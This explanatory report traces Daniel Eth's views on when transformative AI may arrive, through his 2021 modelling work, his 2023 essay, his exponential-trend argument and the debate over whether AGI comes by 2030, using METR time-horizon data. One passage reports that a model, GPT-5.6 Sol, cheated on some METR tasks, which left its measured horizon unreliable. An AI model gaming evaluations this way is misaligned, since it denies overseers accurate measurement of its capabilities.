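# Daniel Eth's public views on when transformative AI may arrive

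## Who Daniel Eth is and how he first modelled the arrival of advanced AI

Daniel Eth is a researcher and commentator who writes about when artificial intelligence might match human abilities and what could follow. His Bluesky profile gives his subject as "AI alignment & memes" and lists the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, as a former affiliation. His interest in forecasting technology dates from his student days. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (2013), Eth, Foust and Whale examined whether anyone could plausibly copy a brain into a computer by 2063. He publishes longer pieces on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites with many readers in AI safety, and short remarks on X and Bluesky. He also comments on other people's LessWrong posts. In March 2025 the research organisation Forethought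 published his report with Tom Davidson on how quickly AI might improve once it automates AI research.

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Much apparent disagreement about dates arises because people are forecasting different levels. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, as AI that changes the world about as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is defined by ability. It means one machine, or many together, that can do or quickly learn almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do. A system that sped up science enormously but could not run a company might be transformative without counting as HLMI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across cognitive work, though authors define it differently.

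Nearly every argument about AI timelines involves two inputs, compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers do more with the same compute.

### The 2021 model

Eth's most detailed treatment of the question is *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, posted on 22 September 2021, which lays out a model for estimating when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and by what method. The post carries his byline but describes group work, and he credits eight collaborators, including David Manheim, Aryeh Englander and Ben Cottier. It is the third of eight posts in a series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, in which the team tried to map the "cruxes" of the debate about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the points on which a change of mind would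 change the conclusion. The team called this version preliminary and was building the map in software so that users could eventually enter their own probabilities and see the results. A summary, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022. Its abstract presents the work as an aid to discussion and decisions and gives no arrival date.

The team first estimates how much compute an HLMI project could buy in each future year, by dividing the project's budget by the price of compute. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021. It may then follow the steep recent trend in AI compute for an uncertain number of years before growing with world GDP. A race between companies would raise it to something like the share of GDP that technology firms spend on research and development. A large government project would raise it to about 1% of the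 richest country's GDP, roughly the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes.

In the model, compute per dollar grows roughly exponentially, following Moore's law in its loose sense, for as long as manufacturers can fit more transistors onto flat silicon chips. After that, it grows at a different rate, about which forecasters disagree widely. Each later year also carries a chance that growth stops altogether. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, may also cap compute per dollar.

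One reader doubted that anyone's forecast depended on the exact year Moore's law ends. Eth replied that some people expect strong growth for a while and then growth less than 20% as fast. If they are right and hardware is the bottleneck, he wrote, a few years' difference in when the slowdown begins could move the arrival date of advanced AI a great deal.

### Several routes, each with its own requirements

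Compute alone does not produce HLMI, so Eth and his collaborators modelled six routes and a catch-all for methods nobody has yet proposed:

- evolutionary algorithms, which would breed intelligence in a simulated environment;
- current deep learning with ordinary improvements;
- hybrids of deep learning and hand-built symbolic reasoning;
- designs that follow cognitive science;
- whole brain emulation or simulation;
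- "neuromorphic" AI, which would borrow the brain's low-level machinery without copying its overall structure.

A route succeeds in the first year when its hardware and software are both ready. For deep learning, software mainly means enough data of the right kind. For brain emulation, it means a scan, a way to turn the scan into a working model, and a simulated body, much the same ingredients Eth and his co-authors listed in 2013. Emulation also has to overcome legal and social resistance. For the catch-all, the team estimated that the field had produced about six serious proposals in the 65 years since 1956, which implies roughly a 9% chance of a new one each year.

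Much of the uncertainty about data concerns what the team calls the hard paths hypothesis, which holds that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence. If that is true, evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce humans, and engineers could have plenty of compute but nothing suitable to train on. A commenter suggested a more hopeful possibility, that several species had reached human-level intelligence but only one had developed technology. Eth thought this very unlikely. He argued that dexterity, language, long life and social living each make intelligence more useful, so they should tend to evolve together. He added that it would take at least ten such species to lower the compute estimate by a factor of ten. He did accept that engineers could easily remove some of evolution's obstacles, such as an unstable climate, from a simulation.

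Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train an HLMI. For this the team leaned on Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 draft report estimated the requirement by comparison with biology. Each comparison supplies an "anchor", and the 2021 post takes four of its five anchors from her with small changes:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up: 86 billion neurons, times the computation each performs in a year, times 18 years, with an adjustment because evolution has already prepared a newborn's brain for learning.
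- The evolution anchor is far larger. It covers all nervous systems from the first neurons to humans, plus the cost of simulating their surroundings. The team multiplies this by a factor for evolution's possible luck and divides it by the speed-up that human engineers might achieve.
- The genome and neural-network anchors start from an assumed number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. Measured scaling laws convert that number into a quantity of training data, and multiplying by the compute needed for each piece of data gives the total.
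- The team's own addition extends the trend of benchmark scores against compute, for systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, until the line reaches human level.

Common opinions about deep learning correspond to different settings of the model. Someone who expects HLMI soon after computers match the brain puts heavy weight on the lifetime anchor and rejects the hard paths hypothesis. Someone who thinks current methods cannot scale to HLMI either accepts that hypothesis or favours the evolution anchor, with a large allowance for luck or for learning algorithms getting stuck.

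For the deep-learning route, the team then reduces the requirement each year to account for algorithmic progress. By default they extrapolate that progress over time, but they also allow for the view that better hardware drives better algorithms. Eth pointed out in a comment that the economist Robin Hanson holds a similar view, in which researchers may always have decent ideas for algorithms but can explore most of them only once hardware improves.

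Three of the five anchors depend on a disputed question, whether the amount of training an AI needs rises in proportion to the length of the tasks it must learn. If it does, an AI that can carry out months-long projects will need an extremely large amount of training. The post gives a reason to doubt that it does. Writing a 1,000-page book might take 100 times as long as writing a ten-page one, but learning to write it presumably does not take 100 times as much training. If the training needed rises more slowly than task length, the three anchors could fall substantially and HLMI could come sooner. The team had not settled how to model this.

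According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's assumptions mostly held up where contemporaries challenged them, but a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most current discussion covers the late 2020s to the 2040s. This is a reason to read the 2021 model for its structure rather than its inputs, which were limited to the figures available that year.

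### Why the earliest route comes out too early

Once every route has a date, the model takes the earliest, because HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds. This is logically right, but it tends to make the estimate too early. Suppose two routes would both succeed in 2060, and a forecaster's estimate for each is equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late. The earlier of the two estimates will be 2050 three times out of four, and its average is 2055. Adding routes makes this bias worse.

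Within a single route, the same effect works in the opposite direction and makes the expected date later. A route needs both hardware and software, so it isn't ready until the later of the two arrives. With the same invented numbers, the later of two estimates averages 2065. Eth noted both biases but corrected neither, because he and his colleagues did not know which was larger.

### Estimating from base rates

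The route-by-route estimate is what forecasters call an inside view, based on how the thing being forecast works. The team added two outside views, which rely on comparable past cases or broad trends. One extrapolates the automation of work until it reaches 100%, or progress in the subfields of AI until enough of them reach human level. It is hard to decide how many subfields are enough. Requiring all of them would make the forecast depend on the most pessimistic specialists, but the median subfield could reach human level without the rest doing so.

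The other outside view is based on how often comparable projects succeed. The post adapts a method from Tom Davidson, later Eth's co-author, and illustrates it with three ambitious scientific projects. Nuclear energy succeeded after about 8 years of serious pursuit and the internet after about 30, while researchers had sought a cure for cancer for about 50 years without success. Two successes in 88 project-years give a success rate of about 2.3% a year.

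That is the chance at the outset, before anyone knows how hard the problem is. Every year of failure is evidence that it is hard, so the chance should fall. The team writes the probability of success in a given year, if success has not come already, as

P = 1/(Y + m)

where Y is the number of years of pursuit so far and m fixes the starting rate. They choose m so that the odds of success reach 50% after the time that the base rate would suggest, here 1/0.023, or about 44 years, which makes m about 44. Counting from 1956, when AI research arguably began, Y is 66 in 2022. The chance of HLMI in that year is then 1/(66 + 44) = 1/110, or about 0.9%.

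The post gives only the yearly figure, so the extension to later years is our own calculation. The chance of getting through 2022 without HLMI is 109/110, the chance for the following year is 110/111, and so on. Most terms cancel when these fractions are multiplied, leaving a probability of 109/(109 + n) that HLMI has not arrived after n years. This falls to one half when n is 109, so the median arrival date on this method alone is about 110 years after 2022, in the early 2130s.

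A second comparison class in the post, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, gives still longer waits. Because history sped up after each revolution, the team counts doublings of the world economy instead of years. It estimates roughly six doublings before the Agricultural Revolution and eight between the two, so two transformations occurred in 14 doublings, which gives a chance of about 14% per doubling. At 3% annual growth, that is about 0.7% a year.

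| Comparison class | Starting chance per year | Start of pursuit | m | Chance in 2022 | Median wait after 2022 (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious scientific projects | 2.3% | 1956 | 44 | 0.9% | about 110 years |
| Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions | 0.7% | 1840 | 143 | 0.3% | about 325 years |

Neither row is Eth's forecast. He introduced the three scientific projects with the condition "if these three were a representative list", and later called the example "dubious". The method also ignores, by design, everything that has happened in AI except that HLMI has not arrived, so a forecaster using it in 2022 would have got the same answer whether or not GPT-3 existed.

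### What happens if compute levels off

The result changes if hardware drives progress. The team then repeats the base-rate calculation with doublings of compute in place of years, treating each doubling as a fresh chance of success. This looks odd when applied to the two revolutions, because it compares growth in ancient economies with growth in computer power. Eth argues that what matters in each era is the main input to the next transition. That input was arguably population before farming and the size of the economy before industry, and it may be compute for HLMI. Compute has lately grown much faster than GDP, so counting in doublings of compute gives far more chances per calendar year.

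It also means that no new chances arise once compute stops doubling. Eth warned that on these estimates a levelling-off of compute would imply "a high probability of very long timelines". On the deep-learning route, both the available compute and the algorithmic progress that had been lowering the amount required would stall. In reply to a reader, however, Eth wondered whether the "bitter lesson", the tendency of methods that exploit large amounts of compute to beat hand-crafted ones, would still hold if compute flattened out, since researchers might then find larger gains elsewhere.

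The last step combines the inside and outside views, with weights that reflect which forecasting methods have suited other technologies. Users can also lower the probability of very short timelines if they believe that imminent HLMI would already be causing more visible disruption. This adjustment is smaller for users who expect a sudden jump in AI research, which would give little warning. The team acknowledged that the software could not represent feedback loops well, such as AI raising GDP and thereby the budget for more AI, a weakness that bears on Eth's later work. The model did include a setting for AI that speeds up algorithmic progress before HLMI arrives.

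A reader also can't infer Eth's own opinions from the model's contents. When someone objected to a claim in it, Eth answered that the model "isn't necessarily endorsing the claim" and only marks it as a potential crux.

### The 2023 argument and Eth's stated odds

Eth gave his own view more directly in *The Importance of AI Alignment, explained in 5 points*, published in February 2023. It introduces AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One of its five points is that advanced AI "might not be that far away". By advanced AI he meant systems that can do almost all the cognitive work humans do, which is close to HLMI.

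Part of Eth's evidence was other people's forecasts. In a 2016 survey, most leading AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and around 30% by 2040, and surveys in 2019 and 2022 had similar results. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2042. Eth also pointed to the range of tasks AI had recently learned, from recognising images to explaining jokes. He also noted that GPT-3 had learned translation and computer coding, though its designers had trained it only to predict the next word in a text.

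His most concrete argument was a calculation about compute. Eth extrapolated the performance of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on reasoning tasks they had not been specifically trained for, and found that models would score near-perfectly on most of these tasks with between 10^28 and 10^31 operations of training. A dollar then bought about 10^17 operations, so a $100 million project could afford 10^25. The shortfall was a factor of a thousand to a million, or 10 to 20 doublings. With compute per dollar doubling every two and a half years, closing the gap would take 25 to 50 years.

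The calculation assumes a fixed budget and fixed algorithms, and both assumptions push the date later. We calculate that each tenfold increase in spending or algorithmic efficiency would bring the date forward by a little over eight years. Eth noted that his estimate could be too long because of algorithmic progress, or too short because a system might score well on these tests and still fall short of advanced AI. Finally, he cited comparisons with the human brain as speculative evidence, including a report with a median date of 2052 for when enough compute to train a brain-like system would become affordable.

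Eth concluded from this that advanced AI had "at least decent odds" of arriving within a few decades, giving a "double-digit percent chance" as an example. A search of his public writing from 2017 to 2026 found nothing closer to a personal forecast, and no median year, percentage tied to a particular date, survey answer or bet. "Double-digit" covers anything from 10% upwards, and "at least" sets only a minimum, so he could have expected advanced AI in the 2030s or thought it would probably take until the next century.

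The training organisation BlueDot hosts a later version of the essay under Eth's name for its courses. This version gives the Metaculus date as 2032 instead of 2042, but the sentence about double-digit odds is unchanged. The page does not show who revised the date, so the new figure is poor evidence that Eth's own view changed.

Eth has been more exact about other people's forecasts than about his own. In 2022 Cotra shortened her personal timeline for transformative AI to a 10% chance by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Eth graphed these figures and found they made arrival less likely in any one year of the late 2020s than in the years just before or after, which he thought unjustified. Lowering the 2026 figure to 5% removed the dip and seemed to him easier to defend. He thought that with timelines so short, even a shift of a few years could affect what people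 did. He also thought the yearly probability fell too steeply after 2040, since nobody could be confident about when compute would plateau. Cotra's figures also implied a 23% chance of arrival between 2036 and 2040 if it had not happened before then, which struck him as "quite high from where we're now standing".

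## Why Eth expects AI progress to stay on its exponential trend

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, it disappointed many people who had expected a leap. In *GPT-5*, a survey of the reactions, Mowshowitz quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of "scaling", the strategy of improving AI by training larger models with more compute. Marcus called GPT-5 a "central icon of the entire scaling approach" to AGI and concluded that the approach hadn't worked.

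On 9 August Eth wrote on Bluesky that GPT-5 had fallen short of OpenAI's hype but was "*exactly* in line with extrapolations from prior AI advancements". He said readers could discount future statements from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, but should still expect fast progress. The day before, he had posted a chart captioned "Incremental improvement along the same exponential trend" and suggested comparing GPT-5 with o3, a model OpenAI had released that April. He didn't name the measure in the caption, but the chart may have been the "time horizon" chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, since he discussed that chart by name two weeks later.

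Eth was separating the expectations that a company's promises set for one product from a trend measured by testing many products in the same way. GPT-5's name suggested a comparison with GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several better models in between, so people who already used o3 noticed only the improvement from o3 to GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI compared the whole jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It found dramatic gains both times on the benchmarks that mattered in each period, though it cautioned that no single objective measure of long-term progress exists.

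Marcus and Eth could both be partly right, because Marcus was talking about one method and Eth about the combined results of all of them. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, seemed to be giving weaker returns than before. This gives Marcus some support. But developers had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards success, and overall progress had not slowed. Altman said that OpenAI was short of chips and had aimed for a smart model that was cheap to run, though it could have built "another giant model". GPT-5 was therefore a poor test of how far scaling could go.

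In May of that year, Eth joked that a chart needed updating because "an entire 5 weeks" had passed. On 6 August, he noted new record results from Anthropic's Claude Opus. After GPT-5's release, he also wondered what would happen when a rival released something better, and thought the story could quickly change from AI "hitting a wall" to OpenAI losing its lead.

### How METR measures a time horizon

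The time horizon measures an AI system's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert, not by how long the AI can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

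An AI agent, meaning a model equipped with tools, attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which in symbols is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5, METR put h at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the length at which the curve predicts success four times out of five, was only about 25 minutes. A curve through those two points gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance at an eight-hour task.

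These averages combine very uneven results. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

METR first published the measure in March 2025. In January, METR (2026) looked back at that original dataset and described a smooth trend in which the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR had also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, but an exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing. That is a fair description of the data, but the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a good fit so far can't rule out growth levelling off later.

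METR's figures for the two models Eth compared support him, though his "exactly" was a slight exaggeration. METR measured o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes and GPT-5, which came out just under four months later, at 2 hours 17 minutes. That growth implies a doubling about every six and a half months.

### From a power law to an exponential trend

Eth explained why he expects such trends in a thread on X on 23 August 2025, which Noosphere89 (2025) preserved on LessWrong in *Exponential increase is the default (assuming it increases at all)*. Eth's "sense" was that the outputs of technological progress generally follow a power law in the inputs, so multiplying the inputs by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The inputs to AI, such as investment, compute and researchers, have been growing roughly exponentially. The output should therefore grow exponentially too, and a chart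 of time horizons with a logarithmic vertical axis should show a straight line.

Eth made the argument in words, but the algebra is short. If x is the input and y the output, a power law says that

y = A × x^k

where A and k are constants. If the input grows exponentially at rate g from a starting value x₀, then x = x₀ × e^(gt) after time t. Substituting gives

y = A × x₀^k × e^(kgt)

which is exponential growth at rate kg. Suppose that k is one half and inputs double every six months. Inputs then quadruple in a year, and output doubles, because the square root of four is two. If inputs slowed to one doubling a year, output would still grow exponentially, but it would take two years to double. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore make the line less steep without necessarily ending the trend.

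Eth offered two kinds of support for the power law. One was that similar relations appear in many places, including the falling price of solar panels as manufacturers gain experience, GDP growth, efficiency gains within AI, and the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training.

The other was theoretical. If ideas get harder to find, finding them at a steady pace takes exponentially growing inputs. If each idea also improves the technology by a similar proportion, a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. For example, if each new idea requires doubling the total effort spent so far and makes the technology 41% better, two ideas take total effort to four times its starting level and make the technology twice as good. This is a power law with k equal to one half. Eth noted that he had defended a similar view in an appendix to his report with Davidson,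 to justify how they defined r, their measure of the returns to software research.

Eth also gave two reasons why inputs grow exponentially. First, some underlying inputs improve independently of AI, most obviously the cost of compute, which has fallen with Moore's law, a trend he thought a similar power law could explain. Second, better AI creates hype, which attracts researchers and investors. He called this reason "a bit fuzzier", since hype could also drive growth that isn't exponential. He supported it by observing that investment and the number of researchers do seem to have grown roughly exponentially, and that developers tend to plan large training runs as multiples of earlier ones.

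The fuzzier reason is the weaker part of the argument, because it makes the growth of inputs depend on what investors believe. If many people had thought GPT-5 was a failure, investment could have fallen even if the measured trend was intact. The theory also concerns how much a technology improves, and it doesn't establish that the length of a task in human hours, which METR's chart uses, is the right measure of improvement. Eth wrote only that the power law "may explain the METR Evals result".

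The LessWrong copy ends with a prediction that AI will master messy tasks along the same curve, only later, and a warning that progress may slow between 2028 and 2030. These paragraphs appear to be Noosphere89's additions, so they are not evidence of Eth's views.

### Why the same evidence lengthened Greenblatt's timeline

Greenblatt looked at much the same data as Eth and concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. He estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, though the speedup may have come from a one-time jump when o3 was released. But he had thought it plausible that progress would be much faster than this, with horizons already at eight hours. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to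 about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

These numbers don't contradict Eth's claim, because the two men were comparing GPT-5 with different expectations. Eth was answering people who thought progress had stalled. Greenblatt was revising a forecast in which much of the chance of very early automation came from progress speeding up sharply. A year of steady progress counts against both possibilities. The following invented numbers show how it can make a stall less likely and early automation less likely too:

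| Pace of progress | Probability before | Probability after a steady year | Chance of automation by the deadline at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster than trend | 25% | 10% | 80% |
| On trend | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Stalled | 25% | 10% | 0% |

The overall chance of automation by the deadline drops from 25% to 16% after the steady year, even though the chance of a stall falls by more than half.

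Greenblatt accepted part of Eth's case. He wrote that progress on or above trend was a reason to expect fairly fast progress for longer and made an early plateau after GPT-4 less likely. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years and reach two weeks around the start of 2028.

Eth and Greenblatt differ more in how far they extrapolate the trend. Greenblatt doubted that time horizons would mean much once AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He also expected a substantial gap, probably more than a year, between that point and the automation of research engineering, and a further gap before AI could do all AI research. Eth explains in his thread why the line might stay straight, but he doesn't say what level on METR's chart would amount to AGI, so the trend doesn't give an arrival date.

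### How reliable the trend is

Most criticisms of the time horizon concern its level, but Eth's argument depends on how fast it grows. METR acknowledges, for example, that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee. If the times for all tasks are too long by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too high, but the doubling time does not change.

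ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this distinction. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong as well.

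A more basic problem is that a doubling may not represent the same amount of progress at every point on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This complicates Eth's power law, because part of the straight line may reflect the choice of human time as the scale. It doesn't suggest that recent progress has been exaggerated, since the easy stretch lies well below the horizons of current models.

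The tasks must also be suitable for automatic scoring, which makes them tidier than most real work. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. METR replies that other domains show similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. That supports Eth's view if the same is true of messy work, which is much harder to measure.

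### What happened in 2026

For software tasks, growth continued and probably sped up. At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she had raised her median forecast to 24. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. Eth's August 2025 prediction of continued fast progress therefore held up on this measure. A search found no comment from him on the 2026 figures.

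The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Within that range, Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from slight to about thirteenfold. METR had few long tasks to test it on. Its January suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and only five of those had measured human times.

In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month it had no estimate it considered reliable for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

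Any forecast based on the chart depends heavily on the doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, compared with the seven months METR first reported. GPT-5's time horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, so a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, is just over six doublings away. The horizon would reach that length in early 2029 if it doubled every seven months, or in autumn 2027 if it doubled every four. Both paths are exponential, so Eth's argument for exponential growth gives no reason to prefer either one.

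On 20 November METR published a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reported that abilities that software can check automatically continued to improve exponentially, but performance on tasks requiring judgment lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings show improvement but can't show whether it was exponential.

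Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, most directly challenges extrapolation from METR's results. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI manages far shorter tasks in real research work. One estimate puts the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-world horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

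A gap that large could still be consistent with Eth's view. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so real work could follow the same trend with a lag of a little over two years if horizons double every four months, or about four years if they double every seven months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, messy work would be on a different trend.

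Four months at one company is too little to establish this, and the 26.7 hours is an estimate converted from a broader index of benchmark scores, not a METR measurement. Some of the employees' requests may also be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% success. Naam answers this objection, along with doubts about the index and the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead.

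Other evidence suggests that progress is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

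In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's jump may be a late version of OpenAI's. Each would then have moved from one exponential trend to a steeper one, which fits Eth's power law if reinforcement learning made inputs grow faster or improved the returns on them. If METR is right, AI's own work has become one of the inputs, and growth could become faster than exponential.

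## Whether AI must arrive by 2030 or be long delayed

Eth's power-law argument depends on inputs that keep growing exponentially, but developers can't multiply their spending on compute forever. Many people therefore conclude that AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer. Benjamin Todd sets out this reasoning in detail in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026.

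Todd reasons that developers are most likely to discover more powerful AI while compute and research labour are growing fastest. Training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. The largest technology companies can afford a training run in 2028 with 100 times GPT-4's compute, but another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars.

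Even with the money, companies would struggle to get enough chips. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. After AI chip production doubled once more, further growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. Todd thinks chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute for AI would grow by about 50% a year.

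Research labour has a similar limit, because steady algorithmic progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and there aren't enough talented researchers for many more increases like that. Todd estimates that if growth in both compute and the workforce slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven. The yearly chance of developing AI that can contribute to AI research would then fall substantially.

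Other estimates also place the limits on compute growth around the end of the decade. Epoch AI found that training compute could technically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, with electricity the most likely constraint, followed by chips. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicted that growth would slow sooner, partly because developers had been lengthening their training runs and probably wouldn't keep doing so.

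### Eth's two replies

In a thread on 24 May 2025, Eth called the "2030 or bust" point "overstated". His Bluesky copy of the first reply doesn't show whom he was answering. Todd's article had come out two months earlier, and the slogan was older than that. Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of slides, lists "It's this decade or bust" among the headings of an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Dwarkesh Patel used the same words on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site in June, after Eth's thread, and immediately qualified them as "Not really bust, more like lower marginal probability per year".

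Eth first addressed the size of the slowdown, citing an Epoch finding that algorithmic progress in pretraining had mattered about half as much as the growth of compute. On that estimate, algorithms account for a third of progress. If compute stopped growing, Eth wrote, progress would "naively" slow by a factor of three, which was "a decent amount, but not enough to say '2030 or bust'".

These parts are shares of an exponential growth rate. Suppose compute quadruples each year, which is two doublings, and better algorithms add a third. Effective compute then grows eightfold a year. If developers stop adding compute, effective compute still doubles each year, so a gain that took one year now takes three.

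Eth's other reply concerned "unhobblings", changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* uses the term for gains such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. Eth thought these changes could take several years to complete. A model trained in 2030 might therefore become much more useful in 2033, even if nobody trained a larger one.

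Both replies imply a wider spread of possible dates, with no sudden drop in probability at 2030. To use invented numbers, if AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in any year at the present pace of progress, and that chance fell in proportion to the pace, the chance of AGI arriving in the ten years after 2030 would be 65% at the present pace and 29% at a third of it. The slowdown would greatly reduce the chance of AGI in the 2030s but still leave it substantial.

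Eth and Todd roughly agree on how much progress could slow. With Eth's factor of three, two years of progress would take six, which is in the middle of Todd's range of five to seven. But Eth assumes that compute growth stops completely and algorithmic progress doesn't slow, while Todd assumes that both slow.

### How much progress would slow

Compute growth would probably slow without stopping. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that the compute of a leading training system was growing 3.55 times a year, mostly because companies kept spending more. At that rate, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2030 system would be unaffordable unless AI had passed major capability thresholds by then. Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chip price-performance improves, about 1.4 times a year. At that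 slower rate, the 2,000-fold increase he projected for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat.

Applying these rates to Eth's two-to-one split between compute and algorithms, we calculate that overall progress would run at about half its former speed. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.4 times a year is about 27% as fast as growth of 3.55 times a year. Compute's contribution therefore falls from 2 parts to 0.53, while algorithms still contribute 1, for a total of 1.53 out of the original 3.

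A commenter on Nesov's post expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use the compute they have. They also guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years if companies stopped adding compute and staff.

The table shows our calculations for these cases, all using Eth's split. In the last two rows, we drop his assumption that algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

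| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace | Time needed for two years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Unchanged | 51% | about 4 years |
| None | Unchanged | 33% | 6 years |
| 1.4 times | Slows as much as compute growth | 27% | about 7.5 years |
| None | Half as fast | 17% | 12 years |

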